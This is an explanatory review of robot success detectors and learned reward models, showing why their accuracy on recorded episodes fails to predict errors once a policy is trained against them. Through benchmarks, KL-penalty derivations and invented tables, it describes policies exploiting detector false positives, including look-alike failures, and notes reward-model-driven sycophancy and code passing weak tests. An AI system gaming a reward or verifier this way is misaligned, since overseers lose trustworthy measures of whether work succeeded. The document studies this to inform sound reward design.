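# Why a success detector's accuracy on recorded data does not show how it will hold up when a policy is trained against it

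## What is a success detector, and what changes when it becomes a reward?

A success detector is a model that takes the instruction for a task and a record of an attempt, usually camera images, and returns a verdict or score for whether the attempt succeeded. Robotics researchers build these models so that a person doesn't have to watch every attempt. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing one robot model, OpenVLA, with its rivals took more than 2,500 attempts and over 100 hours of human work. The counterpart in language-model research is the verifier, which checks an answer and issues the reward.

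Suppose a robot arm is instructed to open a drawer. A program called the policy chooses the arm's movements based on camera images, and one complete attempt is called an episode. When the episode ends, a success detector receives the images and answers yes or no to whether the attempt succeeded. Zhou and colleagues built such a detector by steering the arm by hand for less than ten minutes, saving about 1,000 images of success and failure, and using them to fine-tune a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. For the drawer, the prompt is "Is the drawer open? Answer yes or no". This detector uses only the final scene, while others use the whole video. A VLM used as a success detector is called a VLM judge.

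### From one classifier per task to general reward models

Before VLMs, a success detector was an image classifier that a team trained for a single task, on pictures of that task finished and unfinished. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers in advance on success states and on states from a randomly acting policy, then used the classifiers' output as the reward in three simulated tasks. This worked in a maze, but a robot arm failed to push an object into place, and a four-legged walker that started 3 metres from its goal got no closer than about 2.7 metres. When the researchers kept retraining the classifier during learning, with the current policy's own states as negative examples, the walker came within about 0.6 metres. Some of that gain came from a smoother signal, since the walker also did worse with a true but all-or-nothing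 reward than with the retrained classifier. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the original failure came from the policy fooling the classifier.

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) explained that a policy in training can reach states unlike any in the classifier's training set, and the classifier may mistakenly label them successes. To counter this, they had the robot ask a person to label 25 to 75 states per training run, always choosing the unlabelled state with the highest success score.

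Training a separate classifier for every task does not scale, so Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, recast success detection as visual question answering. The model gets a short clip and a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" They fine-tuned Flamingo, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on clips that people had labelled. On six tasks in which a robot inserts or removes gears, they compared one Flamingo detector with six classifiers, one per task. The classifiers did better on familiar footage, with balanced accuracy (a score for which guessing earns 50%) of 97 to 99% against 82 to 96%, but Flamingo generalised better. On footage from a camera on the other side of the basket, the classifiers lost between 11 and 48 points and Flamingo lost less than 8. In a simulated household, on tasks absent from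 training, Flamingo reached 59% while a specialised model scored at chance. Du and colleagues also wrote that anyone who wanted to use such a detector as a reward should first study the effects of its false positives and false negatives.

Today's success detectors are usually called reward models, and *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods. Some return a verdict, like the drawer detector. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to grade a finished episode from 1 to 5. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues chose grades after simulated trials in which policies learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned yes-or-no verdict, and they preferred five levels to a continuous scale because people label five levels more consistently. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026)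 presents a model that gives every frame a progress score between 0 and 1 and a probability of success. General-purpose products now include success detection as well. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, July 2026) presents a Google model that detects success and failure from raw video and sorts frames into five bands of progress.

### Three jobs for one detector

The same detector can do quite different work, and its mistakes travel a different distance in each case.

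The first use of a success detector is to rank policies. *AutoEval* runs a robot around the clock, uses the detector to score each episode, and reports a success rate for each policy that a user submits. A wrong verdict makes the success rate wrong and may lead somebody to pick the worse policy, but it does not change how either policy behaves.

The second job is filtering training data. A team records many episodes, keeps the ones the detector accepts, and trains a policy to imitate them. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) point out in *FailBench* that a false positive leaves a failed attempt among the examples the policy copies, so the detector's errors can affect behaviour. The damage is limited because the episodes were recorded before the detector judged them, so filtering doesn't produce more of the failures it misses. Filtering can also tolerate a less accurate detector. In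 a small test, Du and colleagues filtered demonstrations of one gear task with the Flamingo detector and with the more accurate classifier, and the resulting policies succeeded in 30% and 33% of 100 trials.

When a detector is used as a reward, its verdicts change the policy, the changed policy produces different episodes, and the detector judges those in turn. If the detector mistakenly favours some kind of failure, that failure becomes more common in the next batch and earns reward again. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, warns that a learning algorithm that raises a classifier's output can discover states that fool the classifier. Filtering carries the same risk when a team repeatedly collects new episodes with the retrained policy and filters them with the same detector, because the filter then acts as a yes-or-no reward. Liang and colleagues explain in their survey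 that selecting among finished episodes requires only that the detector rank them correctly, and that the demands on a detector grow with how hard the training process optimises against it.

### Scoring a detector on 100 episodes

Suppose a policy makes 100 attempts at the drawer and a person labels each one a success or a failure. These labels are the ground truth, meaning they do not depend on the detector being tested. Comparing them with the detector's outputs gives a confusion matrix. The numbers in this example are invented.

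| | Detector accepts | Detector rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open (success) | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Drawer shut (failure) | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The 8 failures that the detector accepts are false positives, and the 4 successes that it rejects are false negatives. Plain accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, here 88%. A detector that rejected everything would still score 80%, because 80 of the 100 attempts failed. Balanced accuracy corrects for this imbalance by averaging the accuracy on successes (16 of 20, or 80%) and the accuracy on failures (72 of 80, or 90%). By this measure the detector scores 85%, and one that rejects everything scores 50%. Navasardyan and colleagues report balanced accuracy for this reason.

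Two easily confused numbers describe the false positives. The false-positive rate is the share of failed episodes that the detector accepts, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of accepted episodes that succeeded, here 16 of 24, or 67%. The other 33%, one minus precision, is the false share of accepted episodes. So a detector that rejects nine in ten failures can still be wrong about a third of the episodes it accepts, and anyone who trains on the accepted episodes trains on those errors too.

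Most detectors first produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a success. *VLAW* (2026), which filters robot episodes with a VLM judge, found that the judge's direct yes-or-no answers were too optimistic. It instead accepted an episode only if the judge gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives. A stricter threshold can also reject real successes, so a confusion matrix describes a detector at only one threshold.

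AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The table's 20 successes and 80 failures make 1,600 pairs. If the success scores higher in 1,440 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and scores that rank every success above every failure give 1. AUROC weights all failures equally, whether they were near misses or hopeless attempts.

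These all measure offline accuracy when they are computed on a fixed set of labelled recordings, which is how developers usually report them.

### What training does with a reward

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy that collects the most reward on average. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, makes actions that led to above-average reward more likely and the others less likely, and repeats with the updated policy. It maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many robot systems give a single reward at the end of the episode. In the drawer case, if episodes have a fixed length and the reward is the detector's yes or no, maximising that sum means maximising the share of episodes the detector accepts. In the table this share is 24%, and the 8 false positives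 count towards it just as the 16 successes do. Training can raise the share by making the policy open the drawer more often or fail more often in ways the detector accepts. When false positives become more frequent because the detector rewards them, this is usually called exploitation, a term that does not imply intent.

KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far training has moved a policy from the initial policy. It is the average, over episodes from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each episode is under the trained policy than under the initial one. Identical policies have a KL distance of zero. As a rough example, suppose we sort episodes into two kinds, and training raises the frequency of one kind from 10% to 50%. The distance is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. Swapping the two policies gives 0.37, so KL distance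 is not a distance in the strict sense, which would be the same in both directions. Researchers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. They also use it to compare policies fairly. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a simulated arm trained on a learned reward came to open the wrong drawer more often. They checked that policies trained on other rewards had moved about as far from the initial policy without that side effect.

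### The episodes do not stay put

Suppose the 80 failures in the table are of two kinds. In 70 of them, the arm misses the handle altogether, and the detector accepts 1. In the other 10, the gripper holds the handle of a shut drawer and blocks the camera's view of the gap, and the detector accepts 7. The detector therefore accepts 8 of the 80, which is the 10% false-positive rate from before. Now suppose training improves the policy until it fails only 20 times in 100, always with its gripper on the handle. If the detector still accepts seven in ten of these failures, its false-positive rate is now 70%, even though the detector hasn't changed. The rate rises because it is an average over a particular policy's failures, weighted by how often that policy produces each kind.

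*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured such a shift in simulation. A robot arm had to place a cube in a tray. A fixed VLM judge recorded verdicts but did not influence training, which used only successes confirmed by the simulator. Training raised the success rate from 67% to an average of 97% across 20 runs. One kind of remaining failure was the hover, in which the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor. The judge accepted 31% of hovers before training and 50% after. After training, a larger share of the hovers were below the tray's rim, where the gap under the cube is hard to see from a low camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

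Only 175 hovers remained, and refitting the policy on every episode, good or bad, had already raised the false-positive rate for hovers to 41%, so part of the increase came from the fitting procedure. Accepted hovers also fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all episodes, so fewer errors got through overall. Still, the false-positive rate rose by more than half, even though the judge never changed and the policy was not rewarded for fooling it.

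Using a success detector as a reward gives the policy an incentive to produce whatever the detector accepts, even when the task has failed. Liang and colleagues, who introduced Robometer, observe that reward models in use often face episodes far from their training data, including failures that arise as a policy explores. The episodes in a held-out test set are chosen before the detector sees them, so every figure in the previous pages is an average over a fixed mixture of failures. Training against the detector shifts that mixture toward failures the detector accepts, so a score on the test set may not predict the detector's errors on the episodes the policy produces.

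## How accurate are current detectors on recorded attempts, and what do the recordings leave out?

Developers tend to test a success detector on the robots and tasks they built it for. To find out how well detectors work on others, Navasardyan and colleagues assembled FailBench, a September 2026 benchmark, from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and 2 simulated. It contains 2,197 attempts, 1,176 of them failures. Each attempt comes with its instruction, a video or a few still frames, and the outcome label from its source. The researchers checked about a quarter of the attempts by eye and replaced any whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

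### One wrong verdict in four

The best of the 13 detectors, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3 Flash, reached a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77 across the sources. It scored 0.90 on one set of deliberate mistakes but 0.60 on recordings of a robot arm fitting parts onto an assembly board, where no detector did better and the average was 0.52.

Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the difference to the visual evidence needed to judge the outcome. Detectors do well when the outcome depends on which object moved and poorly when it depends on contact, such as whether a peg is fully seated. The evidence for contact may fill only a few dozen pixels. When they cropped the images to the region showing that evidence, Gemini 3 Flash gained 2.3 points on average but still scored only 0.59 on assembly.

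Other teams had fine-tuned five of the detectors to recognise robot failures. All five scored below the general-purpose models they started from, though two of the gaps were under half a point. RoboReward-8B, the grading model from Lee and colleagues, scored 0.619, compared with 0.675 for its base model. Guardian, one of the two that nearly matched their base models, scored higher than its base model on the two sources its own developers had built, but about four points lower on the other eleven.

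The specialist model RoboFAC-7B shows how much a published score can depend on the test set. Its developers reported 80.6% plain accuracy on recordings of which 79.7% were failures, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have scored almost as well. On FailBench's balanced sample from the same source, the model labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

General-purpose models tend to make the opposite error, reading ambiguous evidence as success. Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model in the comparison. In one video, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the bowl stays empty, but the model's reasoning placed the apple in the bowl. In another, two of three camera views show grapes still on the table, but the model relied on the third, in which the gripper seems to hold them. The researchers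 followed no fixed protocol and read only a small share of the errors, so these cases illustrate the bias but don't show how common it is. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, give a similar example. They asked GPT-5.3 to score a robot "unfolding the shirt" in a video that showed folding, and the model wrote a program that rewarded any change between frames.

FailBench probably understates what current models can do, because it did not include the strongest models of late 2026. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) tested one newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 268 attempts by low-cost SO-101 arms, a source FailBench also used. GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% balanced accuracy with only four frames per attempt, while Gemini 3 Flash had scored 0.71 on FailBench's sample from that source. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the samples differ.

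Chen also fine-tuned a detector, RoboJev-27B, partly on recordings from those arms. It scored 95.2% on the 268 attempts, against 88.1% for its base model. On 459 attempts from laboratories and robots that were not in the fine-tuning data, it scored 78.2%, slightly below the base model's 79.4%. GPT-6 Astra's AUROC on those 459 attempts was about 0.86, meaning it ranked the failure above the success in roughly one success-failure pair in seven. Detectors can now score well on a familiar robot, but those scores still don't carry over reliably to an unfamiliar one.

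### Making failures out of successes

Public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so anyone building a test set has to find or create failures. Lee and colleagues used two methods to create most of the failures in RoboRewardBench from successful demonstrations.

One method keeps the video and changes the instruction. Given a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, a language model might write "place pepper in the shelf", which the video partly satisfies, or "clean the pot on the stove", which it doesn't satisfy at all. The pipeline generates a command for each grade from 1 to 4, and the original instruction is graded 5. The other method keeps the instruction and cuts the video short, so the robot appears to stop partway through the task. A VLM discarded examples whose grade didn't fit, and a person also checked every example in the test set. The finished benchmark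 has 2,831 episodes.

Lee and colleagues scored 22 models by mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's grade and the correct one. RoboReward-8B came first with 0.665, ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.691 and GPT-5 at 0.811. The best scores have improved only modestly since January 2026. In November, Memmel and colleagues reported 0.63 for GPT-6 Astra when it described the video before grading it, and the same score for GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt and maximum reasoning. They also suspect that Gemini 4 Argon was trained on another public benchmark they used, which is a risk for any test set that anyone can download.

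Mean absolute error also does not show someone choosing a reward how often a model accepts failures, because it counts a grade two levels too high the same as one two levels too low. Lee and colleagues show one such false positive from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data. A robot gripper toppled over beside a drawer that stayed shut, and the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. When prompted to describe the video, the model wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled.

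### The same video under another wording

Each video in these benchmarks comes with one instruction, though people can word the same request in many ways. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) generated 21,673 rewordings of the instructions for 2,390 RoboRewardBench trajectories, about nine for each. Some replaced words with synonyms, some rearranged the sentence, and some turned an action ("put the radish in the bowl") into a goal ("the radish should be in the bowl") or the reverse. The researchers discarded a rewording if any of three language models flagged a change in meaning. In a sample of 210, this filter caught 24 of the 25 rewordings that human annotators thought had changed the meaning.

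The researchers counted a contradiction whenever the same video got a failing grade (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing grade (4 or 5) under another. When the rewording switched between action and goal, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced contradictions on 61% of videos, GPT-5.1 on 30% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16%. These rates are higher than the effect of any one rewording because a single differing verdict among nine counts as a contradiction. For GPT-5.1, a given rewording reversed the original verdict about 10% of the time.

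Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably reduced contradictions. The two RoboReward models were more consistent, with contradictions on 9% and 11% of videos, but they had an advantage because their training data came from the same pipeline as the test videos. Jeung and colleagues cut a small model's contradiction rate from 20% to 6% by penalising it during training for giving different grades to different wordings.

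This matters for training because a run on one task usually repeats one instruction throughout. If that wording makes the detector accept a certain failure, the detector will repeat the error every time that failure occurs. A benchmark score is an average over thousands of instructions, so it is little guide to the detector's accuracy on any one of them.

### Where the failures come from

How a failure happened affects how it looks on video, and therefore what testing a detector on it can show. The following counts group FailBench's failures by source.

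| Origin of the failure | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A policy failed while attempting the task | 637 | 54% |
| A person steering the robot failed by accident | 211 | 18% |
| Somebody staged the mistake | 168 | 14% |
| Somebody altered a recording or its label afterwards | 100 | 9% |
| Undocumented | 60 | 5% |

Staged failures contain mistakes that a person thought of. Accidental failures by a human operator are more natural, but a person's mistakes may not resemble a policy's. The 637 policy failures are closest to what a detector would have to judge while a policy trains against it, and 300 of them come from simulation.

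RoboRewardBench has a larger share of manufactured failures. Policies produced 1,000 of its episodes, all from RoboArena, a project in which several laboratories evaluate robot policies on their own tasks. The other 1,831 come from successful demonstrations. The failures among them are demonstrations with a changed task description or a shortened recording, so they show a robot competently doing a different task or stopping early, rather than botching an attempt. The headline error also weights the benchmark's 23 data sources equally, so RoboArena gets only about 4% of the weight even though it supplies 35% of the episodes.

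The descriptions of these sources do not suggest that any of the policies was trained against the detectors under test. The policies' failures are therefore a reasonable guide to a detector's false-positive rate on an initial policy, but a weaker guide once training has changed the mix of failures.

Test sets also leave out the attempts that are hardest to judge. Navasardyan and colleagues dropped attempts that one source labelled "suboptimal", attempts that another labelled as partial progress, and attempts graded 4 out of 5 in RoboRewardBench. From RoboArena they chose failures that had got about a quarter or half of the way through the task. Chen collected 200 videos from public community datasets and found that 65 did not clearly show whether the robot had succeeded, so the accuracy figure for that set covers only the other 135. Leaving out ambiguous attempts is sensible for grading a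 detector fairly, but every episode in a training run needs a reward, so the detector has to judge the ambiguous ones too unless it is built to abstain.

Liang and colleagues argue in their survey that even natural recordings contain few of the most informative cases, such as attempts in which the robot moves without having any effect, puts the object in the wrong place, or achieves the goal and then undoes it. In ordinary successes, movement, elapsed time and completion all go together, so a detector can score well by tracking movement or time instead of completion. Their own benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, has 1,117 videos of real robots and pairs attempts that differ in the condition that matters. Of the 27 models they tested, the best ranked whole attempts well enough to select or filter data, but none gave any signal when the camera view needed to judge the attempt was missing.

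### What 2,000 recordings can miss

Some failures will be missing from a test set because they are rare. Suppose a policy produces one kind of failure once in 10,000 attempts, and a team records 2,000 independent attempts by that policy. The probability that none of them contains the failure is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. To have a 95% chance of recording it at least once, the team would need about 30,000 attempts, more than thirteen times as many as FailBench has.

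If a detector wrongly accepts one more of FailBench's 1,176 failures, its false-positive rate rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A team could find that mistake only by looking at individual errors, and would have little reason to think it mattered more than the others.

The length of the training run also affects whether such a rare failure matters. Lee and colleagues trained their real robots for 6,000 steps, with episodes of at most 70 steps. If every episode had run to the limit, there would have been about 86, and the chance of a one-in-10,000 failure occurring at its original frequency would have been under 1%. In a simulated run of 100,000 episodes, the failure would be expected to occur about ten times, and the detector could reward it each time.

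The calculation also assumes that the recordings come from the policy about to be trained. Benchmarks use recordings of other policies, often on other robots, and those policies may never produce the failure. In that case, a larger benchmark of the same kind would not contain it either.

### The case for collecting bad behaviour

An obvious response is to collect better recordings of failures, and Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, call on robotics researchers to do this on a large scale. Laboratories and companies already produce failures every day while testing and debugging, but they usually discard the recordings because the dominant training method imitates successes. Tian and colleagues want them to publish these recordings, generate more in simulation, and have people label them in detail.

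Three reward models agreed with human evaluators 72 to 77% of the time about which of two RoboArena attempts at picking and placing objects was better. On tasks that involved a tool, agreement fell to between 52 and 62%, where guessing gives 50%. The models tended to reward visible progress and overlook harm along the way. When a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some beside the plate, two of the three kept raising the reward.

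Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to the prompt of one of the models. Written descriptions made almost no difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a reward for each moment of the failed attempt improved it by about 10% on the hardest ones. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the experiment supports collecting failures when the task is already known, but it doesn't show how far the benefit would extend to other tasks.

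One objection is that better sensors would help more than better data, since a camera cannot sense by touch whether a grip is secure. Tian and colleagues answer that people judged these attempts correctly from what they could see. That answer is convincing for spilled nuts but less so for FailBench's assembly recordings, where contact decides the outcome. Four of FailBench's sources also recorded force or sound, but none of the detectors received those signals.

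Another proposal is to have the detector report how uncertain it is, which would avoid the work of collecting failures. But Tian and colleagues point out that the false-positive rate is defined on failures, so it is very hard to calibrate with successes alone. A detector that reports its uncertainty therefore still needs some real failures to set its threshold.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues provides a stronger argument for manufactured failures. They trained a smaller version of their model without any relabelled or shortened videos, leaving only the RoboArena attempts and the original successful demonstrations. Its error across the benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Lee and colleagues conclude that natural failures from a single type of robot are too narrow for training a general detector. However, most of the benchmark's failures came from the same pipeline as the removed training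 examples. On the RoboArena attempts, which came from running policies, the error was 0.797 without the manufactured failures and 0.806 with them. The manufactured examples helped the model recognise more failures of the same kind, but did not measurably improve its performance on natural failures.

Natural failures seem to have a similar limit. Chen's training data included real policy failures, and the fine-tuned detector improved by seven points on the robot they came from but did not improve on unfamiliar robots. The best data for a planned training run would therefore be failures by the same robot on the same task, preferably from the policy about to be trained. A team can record those failures before training starts, but not the ones that training against the detector will add.

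## How can a detector that is rarely wrong still mislead a policy?

As the drawer example showed, a detector's false-positive rate, f = P(accepted | failed), also depends on the policy, because the policy determines which failures occur. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models that keep only answers a verifier rates highly, defines the rate relative to the model that produces the answers.

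The rate f can also rise while the false share of accepted episodes falls. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found on three programming benchmarks that verifiers accept a larger fraction of wrong programs when a more capable model wrote them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found on two of those benchmarks that programs which pass the tests are more often wrong when a weak model wrote them. Both can be true because a weak model writes many more wrong programs and few correct ones, so its wrong programs can make up a larger share of those that pass even if a smaller fraction of them are accepted.

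### What ideal training does to a yes-or-no verdict

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r] − β × KL(π, π₀),

where E_π[r] is the average reward, π₀ is the initial policy and β sets the size of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy has a simple form, and the proof takes only a few lines.

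Write π(τ) for the probability that a policy produces episode τ, and r(τ) for that episode's reward. Now define

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z.

This multiplies each episode's initial probability by exp(r/β), so high-reward episodes gain the most, and then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(τ) = β ln(π*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β ln Z. When we put this in place of the reward, the π₀ terms cancel and the objective becomes

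β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on π. KL distance is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best π is π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same argument for agents that act over many steps.

The formula assumes that training can reach any distribution over episodes. Training a real robot policy can't, because the policy controls only the robot's movements and a neural network can't represent every distribution. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat the formula as the ideal that standard algorithms approximate when they run for long enough on a flexible enough model.

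A yes-or-no detector pays a reward of 1 or 0. Each accepted episode then gets the weight w = exp(1/β), and each rejected one gets the weight 1. Among the initial policy's failures, the detector accepts a share f and rejects a share 1 − f, so after training the false-positive rate is

wf / (wf + 1 − f).

With f = 1% and w = 100 (a β of about 0.22), this comes to 1/(1 + 0.99), or about 50%. The detector's verdict on any given episode has not changed, but training has made rejected failures a hundred times rarer relative to accepted ones.

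As β approaches zero, w grows without limit and the rejected episodes vanish. Dorner and colleagues prove that the best policy then behaves like rejection sampling, which means running the initial policy repeatedly and keeping only the episodes the detector accepts. The only failures left are ones the detector accepts, so the false-positive rate reaches 100% for every detector that accepts any of the initial policy's failures, however few.

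### One detector, two policies

The harm from a 50% false-positive rate depends on how many failures remain. As an invented example, suppose a detector accepts 95% of successes, 0.5% of ordinary failures, and every look-alike failure, meaning one that looks like a success, such as when the gripper hides the front of a shut drawer. Look-alikes make up 0.5% of all episodes.

In 10,000 episodes from a policy that succeeds 20% of the time, the detector would accept 1,900 of the 2,000 successes, about 40 of the 7,950 ordinary failures and all 50 look-alike failures. Its accuracy would be 98.1%, and about 90 of the 1,990 episodes it accepts, or 4.5%, would be failures.

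If 10,000 episodes come from a policy that succeeds 1% of the time, the detector accepts 95 of the 100 successes, about 49 of the 9,850 ordinary failures and the same 50 look-alikes. Its accuracy rises to 99.0% because more of the episodes are ordinary failures, which are easy to reject. But 99 of the 194 episodes it accepts, or 51%, are failures.

The next table applies the formula for ideal training to both policies, with w = 100.

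| | 20% policy, before | 20% policy, after | 1% policy, before | 1% policy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 20% | 92% | 1% | 33% |
| Accepted failures, as a share of all episodes | 0.9% | 4.3% | 1.0% | 34% |
| False-positive rate | 1.1% | 53% | 1.0% | 50% |
| False share of accepted episodes | 4.5% | 4.5% | 51% | 51% |
| Detector's accuracy | 98.1% | 95.6% | 99.0% | 66% |

The false-positive rate ends above 50% in both cases. This does little harm for the first policy, which fails only about 8% of the time after training. The second policy produces slightly more accepted failures than successes, and the detector's accuracy falls from 99% on the policy's initial episodes to 66% on its episodes after training. Someone who saw only the share of accepted episodes rise from 2% to 66% might conclude that the robot had learned the task.

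The usual offline scores would not have revealed the problem. Balanced accuracy is about 97% on both initial policies. AUROC would not reveal it either, because look-alikes make up only 50 of the weaker policy's 9,900 failures. A detector could score every look-alike above every success and lose just half a percentage point of AUROC.

### Why the false share can stay fixed

In the table, training does not change the share of accepted episodes that are failures. The formula multiplies the probability of every accepted episode by the same factor, w/Z, whether or not the episode succeeded. Training on a yes-or-no verdict can therefore make accepted failures much more common, but it makes accepted successes more common by the same factor. As w grows, the policy's success rate approaches the precision the detector had on the initial policy, which is 95.5% for the stronger policy and 49% for the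 weaker one.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested something close to this prediction on language models that write code. The verifier was a set of about three tests per task, and a program earned reward by passing them. To find false positives, Zhang ran the rewarded programs through a second set of about 105 tests per task. The models were trained using GRPO without a KL penalty. GRPO sampled eight programs at a time for a task and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

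Over 400 training steps, the share of rewarded programs that were false positives went from 14.5% in the first quarter of the run to 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The share was also flat in a second model and fell slightly in a third, and a continuation to twice the length showed no growth. False positives remained concentrated on the tasks where they had occurred before training. They made up 46% of rewarded programs on the 77 tasks whose small test set had accepted wrong programs from the untrained model, compared with 2% on the other 173 tasks. Zhang's explanation is the same as the formula's, that a correct and an incorrect program earn the same reward when both pass, so the reward does not distinguish between them.

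The damage was also small. A control run that used the larger test set as its reward finished only 0.2 percentage points ahead on held-out tasks. But the larger set is also sometimes wrong. When Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives from the first model, only about 48% were actually wrong programs. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a longer run on a larger model could behave differently. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, all the passing programs were false positives, so all of the reinforcement in those groups went to wrong code.

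*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) describes one way training can depart from the ideal formula. It analyses a policy that chooses among a few outcomes while training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. Suppose outcomes i and j earn the same reward, which exceeds the current average by A. Then ln(pᵢ/pⱼ), the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, changes at the rate A × (pᵢ − pⱼ). The more common outcome becomes even more likely relative to the other, because the algorithm samples it more often and so reinforces it more often.

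We can apply this equation to the two policies above by treating accepted successes, accepted failures and rejected episodes as three outcomes. By the time the detector accepts 90% of episodes, the stronger policy's false share has fallen from 4.5% to 0.8%, while the weaker policy's has risen from 51% to 58%. The weaker policy's share reaches 67% at 99% acceptance. The same process therefore reduces the false share when most accepted episodes are real successes and increases it when most are failures.

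These figures are illustrative, since they treat each group as a single behaviour. If a robot could succeed in twenty ways but had one reliable way of fooling the detector, that failure could be the most common single behaviour even for a fairly good policy. A KL penalty also counteracts the drift, because the penalised objective is highest when the ratio stays fixed. Zhang saw no drift even without a penalty, which suggests that the drift can be slow or that other effects can hide it.

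The formula also assigns zero probability to any episode that had zero probability under the initial policy, whatever its reward. Real training adjusts parameters that affect many movements at once, so reinforcing one behaviour can create another that the initial policy never showed. Luo and colleagues therefore call the formula a first-order description of full fine-tuning. If the new behaviour is a failure that the detector accepts, neither the initial false-positive rate nor the initial false share reflects it.

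### Graded scores and the first-order rule

Many detectors return a score instead of a verdict, and then two accepted episodes no longer earn the same reward. To see which outcomes grow, take any outcome c, such as look-alike failures. Its probability after training is its initial probability, times the average of exp(r/β) over episodes with that outcome, divided by the average of exp(r/β) over all episodes. When β is large, training is gentle and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. This gives

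p(c) ≈ p₀(c) × [1 + (E[r | c] − E[r]) / β].

An outcome becomes more common when its mean reward exceeds the mean over all episodes. That overall mean may be very low when most attempts fail badly, so an outcome can become more common even if it scores lower than success.

The rule still holds as training gets stronger, as long as both means come from the current policy. In another invented example, successes score 0.8, look-alike failures 0.6 and all other failures 0.1. The initial policy's mean score is 0.22, so successes and look-alikes should both become more common at first.

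| | Initial | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 10% | 27% | 62% | 88% | 98% |
| Look-alike failures | 10% | 18% | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Other failures | 80% | 54% | 15% | 1% | 0% |

Look-alikes more than double, then become less common once the policy's mean score passes 0.6. This happens even though the detector ranks every success above every failure, so its AUROC is 1, and would classify every episode correctly with a threshold of 0.7. Look-alikes increase at first because the detector gives these failures 0.6 when most other attempts score 0.1. A KL penalty or a limited training budget can easily stop training in the middle of the table, where look-alikes are most common.

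Using the thresholded verdict as the reward instead of the score would fix this example, because look-alikes would get no reward. But it would also discard information about partial progress, which helped policies learn faster in RoboReward's simulated trials.

Shapira and colleagues derived the rule to explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's false belief. If people who compare answers tend to prefer the agreeable ones, a reward model trained on their choices gives agreement a higher mean score, and training against that model makes agreement more common. They found this difference in mean score in every combination of model and dataset they tested, though only on some of the prompts. They also show that, for a given difference in weights, the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the initial model already agrees. A behaviour that the initial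 model almost never shows therefore changes little at first, even if it earns a high reward. Luo and colleagues later applied the rule to robots to predict which failures a learned reward would encourage.

The rule also explains why random errors are less dangerous. Random false positives raise the mean reward of every kind of failure by the same amount, so no kind gains an advantage over the others. They only narrow the gap in mean reward between success and failure. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the narrowed gap as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

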